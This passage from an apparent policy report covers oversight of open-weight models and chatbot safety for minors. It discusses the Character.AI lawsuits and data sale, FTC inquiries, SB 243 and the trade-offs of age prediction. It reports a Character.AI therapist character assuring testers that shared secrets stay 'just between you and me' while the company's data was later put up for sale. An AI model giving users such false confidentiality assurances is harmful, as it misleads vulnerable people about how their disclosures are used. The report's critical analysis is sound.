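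Hosts could report monthly totals for each model, by country and industry, without handing over conversations. They could show what people use the models for through automated summaries like those Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Hosts can also check the identity of customers who want a lot of computing power, and cut off those who attack others. A law would have to limit how long hosts keep records, since privacy is one of the main reasons to choose an open model.

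Download counts are a rougher measure. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1. Such counts show which models are spreading but not how much people use them, because one download can serve a million customers and a developer's automated tests can download the same file every day.

Models are also hard to track by name, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help a bank discover that its customer-service software runs on Qwen. None of these methods would find a criminal running a model on a private server, so they are much better for studying social impact and dependence than for detecting serious misuse.

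### Whether to restrict release

The case for restricting release is that nobody can undo it. The House chairmen cite reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran that model privately, no provider could have detected the attack in advance or cut off the attacker's access.

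Opponents of a ban can point to the uses that privacy, low prices and independence make possible. Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. That argument deserves weight because the companies' own programmes left out many organisations. An American ban would also push users who need an open model toward China, because it would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo but not Moonshot from publishing K3. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

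A general ban would therefore have large drawbacks and achieve little. A better rule would restrict only models that exceed a published danger threshold. Governments could test each major model between its launch and the release of its weights, an interval that was 12 days for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If a model fell below the threshold, the developer could release its weights immediately. Otherwise, the developer would have to wait while defenders used the hosted version to find and fix flaws.

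Such a rule would need China's cooperation to work well, since the leading open models are Chinese. Beijing's proposed licences could provide a way to apply it, and both countries have reason to protect their banks. But a delay would not help with biology, because nobody can send out a patch for a biological vulnerability. If tests showed that a model gave substantial help in designing a pathogen, the developer should keep the weights private.

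## Age limits and safety duties for chatbots

With consumer chatbots, officials worry about harm to users, especially children, whereas vetted access, export controls and pre-release reviews are mostly meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers. Officials worry most about companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. One of the best known is Character.AI, where users talk to characters that they or others have created.

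### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that year, and other families later sued too. Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026. Because of the settlements, no court decided in those cases whether the chatbot had caused a death.

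In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. No US law required this, and the lawsuits were probably a major reason for the change. Lawsuits can change a product before legislators agree on a rule, but somebody has to be harmed first, and a private settlement gives other companies no ruling to follow. By June 2026 families had filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies, according to MLex (2026).

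### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its 6(b) power, which lets it compel answers for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose.

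The FTC (2025) asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. These questions cover everyday harm to children, which the state laws on catastrophic risk leave out.

The public has learned almost nothing from the answers so far. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that data was arriving, but that the report would come out "sometime next year". Such studies usually take about five years, so this would be quick for the FTC, but it is still slow for this industry, and one of the seven companies has since gone bankrupt.

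Ferguson wants to understand the market before suing anyone, and hopes the findings will help legislators who now rely on anecdotes and a few notorious cases. That is a sensible use of a compulsory study, but legislators are not waiting for it. The FTC could help them sooner by publishing interim totals, such as how many minors the seven companies believe they serve. In the summer of 2026, the agency opened a separate investigation into risks to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

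### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which the company published voluntarily in October 2025, estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number at 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% might be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

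OpenAI relies on software to recognise such conversations. As with rare misuse, even very accurate software can raise more false alarms than correct ones, a problem OpenAI acknowledges.

Suppose that only 0.05% of ChatGPT's users, or 400,000 people, really showed signs of suicidal planning, and that the software caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, such as a novelist writing a sad scene. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake. The flagged users would make up 0.14% of all users, which is almost the same as OpenAI's estimate but nearly three times the true share.

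OpenAI could correct for such errors by having people check a sample, but it did not publish error rates with the estimate. The figure could also be too low, because some people in danger never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. The estimates are good evidence that a very large number of people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but they do not show whether ChatGPT made those people better or worse, or how many were minors.

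Software accurate enough to estimate a rough total may be too inaccurate for decisions about individuals. In the example, about seven in ten flagged users are not in danger. Showing them a hotline number does little harm, but calling their parents or the police could do a lot. Missing a real emergency is even worse. When researchers tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in 2026, it failed to report unsafe conversations to parents in time, according to Klein's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026).

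### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in California, and imposes five main duties or liabilities:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI.
- The operator needs a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Without a protocol, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to users at all.
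- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
- From July 2027 the operator must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.
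- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees.

Families can sue under this law without persuading an official to act, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the $1,000 minimum makes a case possible even if the financial loss is small. An operator that left out a required reminder for 50,000 minors would owe at least $50 million if all of them could show an injury.

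The reports will give officials information that the catastrophic-risk laws do not, including a yearly count of how often each operator referred users to crisis services. Officials will need to interpret this count carefully, because it may rise when more users are in distress or when an operator makes its software more sensitive.

The law excludes some products, including voice-activated assistants, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies with general-purpose chatbots may struggle to tell whether it covers them. For example, a pupil might use the same chatbot for both an essay and comfort.

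A bigger weakness is that the extra duties apply only if the operator "knows" that a user is under 18, so an operator that never asks has fewer duties than one that tries to find out. A better law would also cover operators that have good reason to believe a user is a minor.

### Bills and laws that set an age limit

SB 243 lets minors use companion chatbots. In April 2026 the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a stricter bill that would bar children and teenagers from using them. Committee members acknowledged that the bill would be hard to pass, and it had not become law by June. That month, MLex counted more than 35 states that had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots. At least seven, including California, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Oregon and Washington, had passed specific rules on how chatbots interact with minors.

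Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes in September 2025 for companion chatbots. From March 2026, the codes require these chatbots to use age checks and keep sexual and self-harm material from children. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, though younger teenagers could use them with a parent's consent.

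### Finding out who is a child

How well an age limit works depends on how a company learns a user's age. The simplest method is to ask. This costs almost nothing and collects little information, but a 12-year-old can type in a false year of birth.

A company can instead use software to predict a user's age from clues in their account, such as what they talk about and when. OpenAI applies its teenage settings to accounts whose users it believes are 13 to 17, according to Pedro's *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (2026). Most users notice nothing and hand over no documents, but the software has to analyse what people do with the chatbot and will get some ages wrong.

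Checking a passport or driving licence is usually the most reliable way to verify age, though a child can borrow a parent's. It also ends anonymity and shuts out people without ID. Security professionals accept identity checks in return for stronger hacking tools, but someone who wants to ask about a sexually transmitted disease has much less reason to accept them.

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, 10% of them minors. Its age predictor catches 95% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The company would restrict 9.5 million minors and miss 500,000. It would also restrict 4.5 million adults, almost a third of everyone restricted.

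The company could tune the predictor to identify more minors, but it would then wrongly flag more adults. If the predictor identified 99% of minors and wrongly flagged 15% of adults, the company would miss 100,000 minors and restrict 13.5 million adults.

In the original example, the 4.5 million wrongly flagged adults would have to prove their age to get the full service back, while the 0.5 million minors the predictor missed would not. That is far better for privacy than asking all 90 million adults for documents. But the software would probably make more mistakes with some groups than with others. For example, it may flag adults who are finishing school late or parents who use the chatbot to help with homework. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged adults had no accepted document, 450,000 would remain restricted.

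When age prediction mistakes an adult for a minor, the seriousness of the error depends on the restriction. An adult who loses sexual role-play until they show a licence has a small complaint, but one who loses the whole service, including years of saved conversations, has a serious one. Age prediction is therefore better suited to turning on protective settings than to enforcing a complete ban.

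### Who gets the conversations

Age checks and suicide protocols give companies more sensitive information about their users. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to registered minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

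Constantin reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) that users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale also included the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, though these scores may have helped protect somebody.

Character.AI's privacy policy promised, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, one of the company's therapist characters went further when consumer groups tested it, telling them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

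The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash, and the proposed agreement did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made Character.AI disclose that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

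Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and chats that users had written as minors, and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that chatbot laws require. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the buyer would keep the service running and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

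Leaving out minors' accounts is an improvement, and the states had asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations. But it can protect only the children whom Character.AI recognises as children. The adult data may include chats by a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20. It may also include chats by someone who wrote to a character at 16 and has since turned 18, because the announcement refers to "under-18 users" and not to chats written by minors. The buyer also gets the AI models, and leaving out an account does not remove anything a model may have learned from it. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how Character.AI had built the models.

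Adults have less protection. The announcement says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but this is another voluntary promise, and the company has no record to judge it by. SB 243 does not help, because it regulates how chatbots treat users, not who may buy their conversations. Legislators could let users delete their chats before a sale and require any buyer to honour the privacy policy that applied when users wrote their messages. They should also require companies to delete identity documents as soon as they confirm a user's age, so that the documents cannot be sold if the company goes bankrupt.

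### What young people could lose

A ban on companion chatbots would be easier to justify if the chatbots made young people lonely. But people who use AI as a friend could be lonelier than others without chatbots being the cause. Lonely people may be more likely to look for a companion, or something else, such as bullying or a move to a new town, could lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether they became lonelier after they began using a companion chatbot. An experiment that randomly asked some existing adult users to stop for a few weeks would provide stronger evidence, though it might miss slow effects.

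A ban could take away a source of support for young people. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have gone to a parent or doctor and how many would have told no one. A gay teenager with hostile parents may have good reasons to prefer a chatbot, and rules that require alerts to parents could put that teenager in danger.

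In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues against age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls help families who set them up but do little for a child whose parents don't know the chatbot exists.

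Age limits also restrict speech. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, which helps states defend limits on sexual chatbots. The ruling helps much less with banning minors from chatbots that also discuss history or religion, since minors have a right to read about both. Courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers. At an early stage of the Setzer case, the judge declined to treat them as protected speech, and the case settled before a final ruling.

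This evidence makes a good case for keeping minors away from sexual role-play and from characters that pose as therapists, but a much weaker one for keeping them off chatbots altogether. Companies could switch on protective settings whenever a user is probably a minor, and ask for documents only from adults who want the restricted features. Crisis referrals should work for everyone, whatever age the software estimates.
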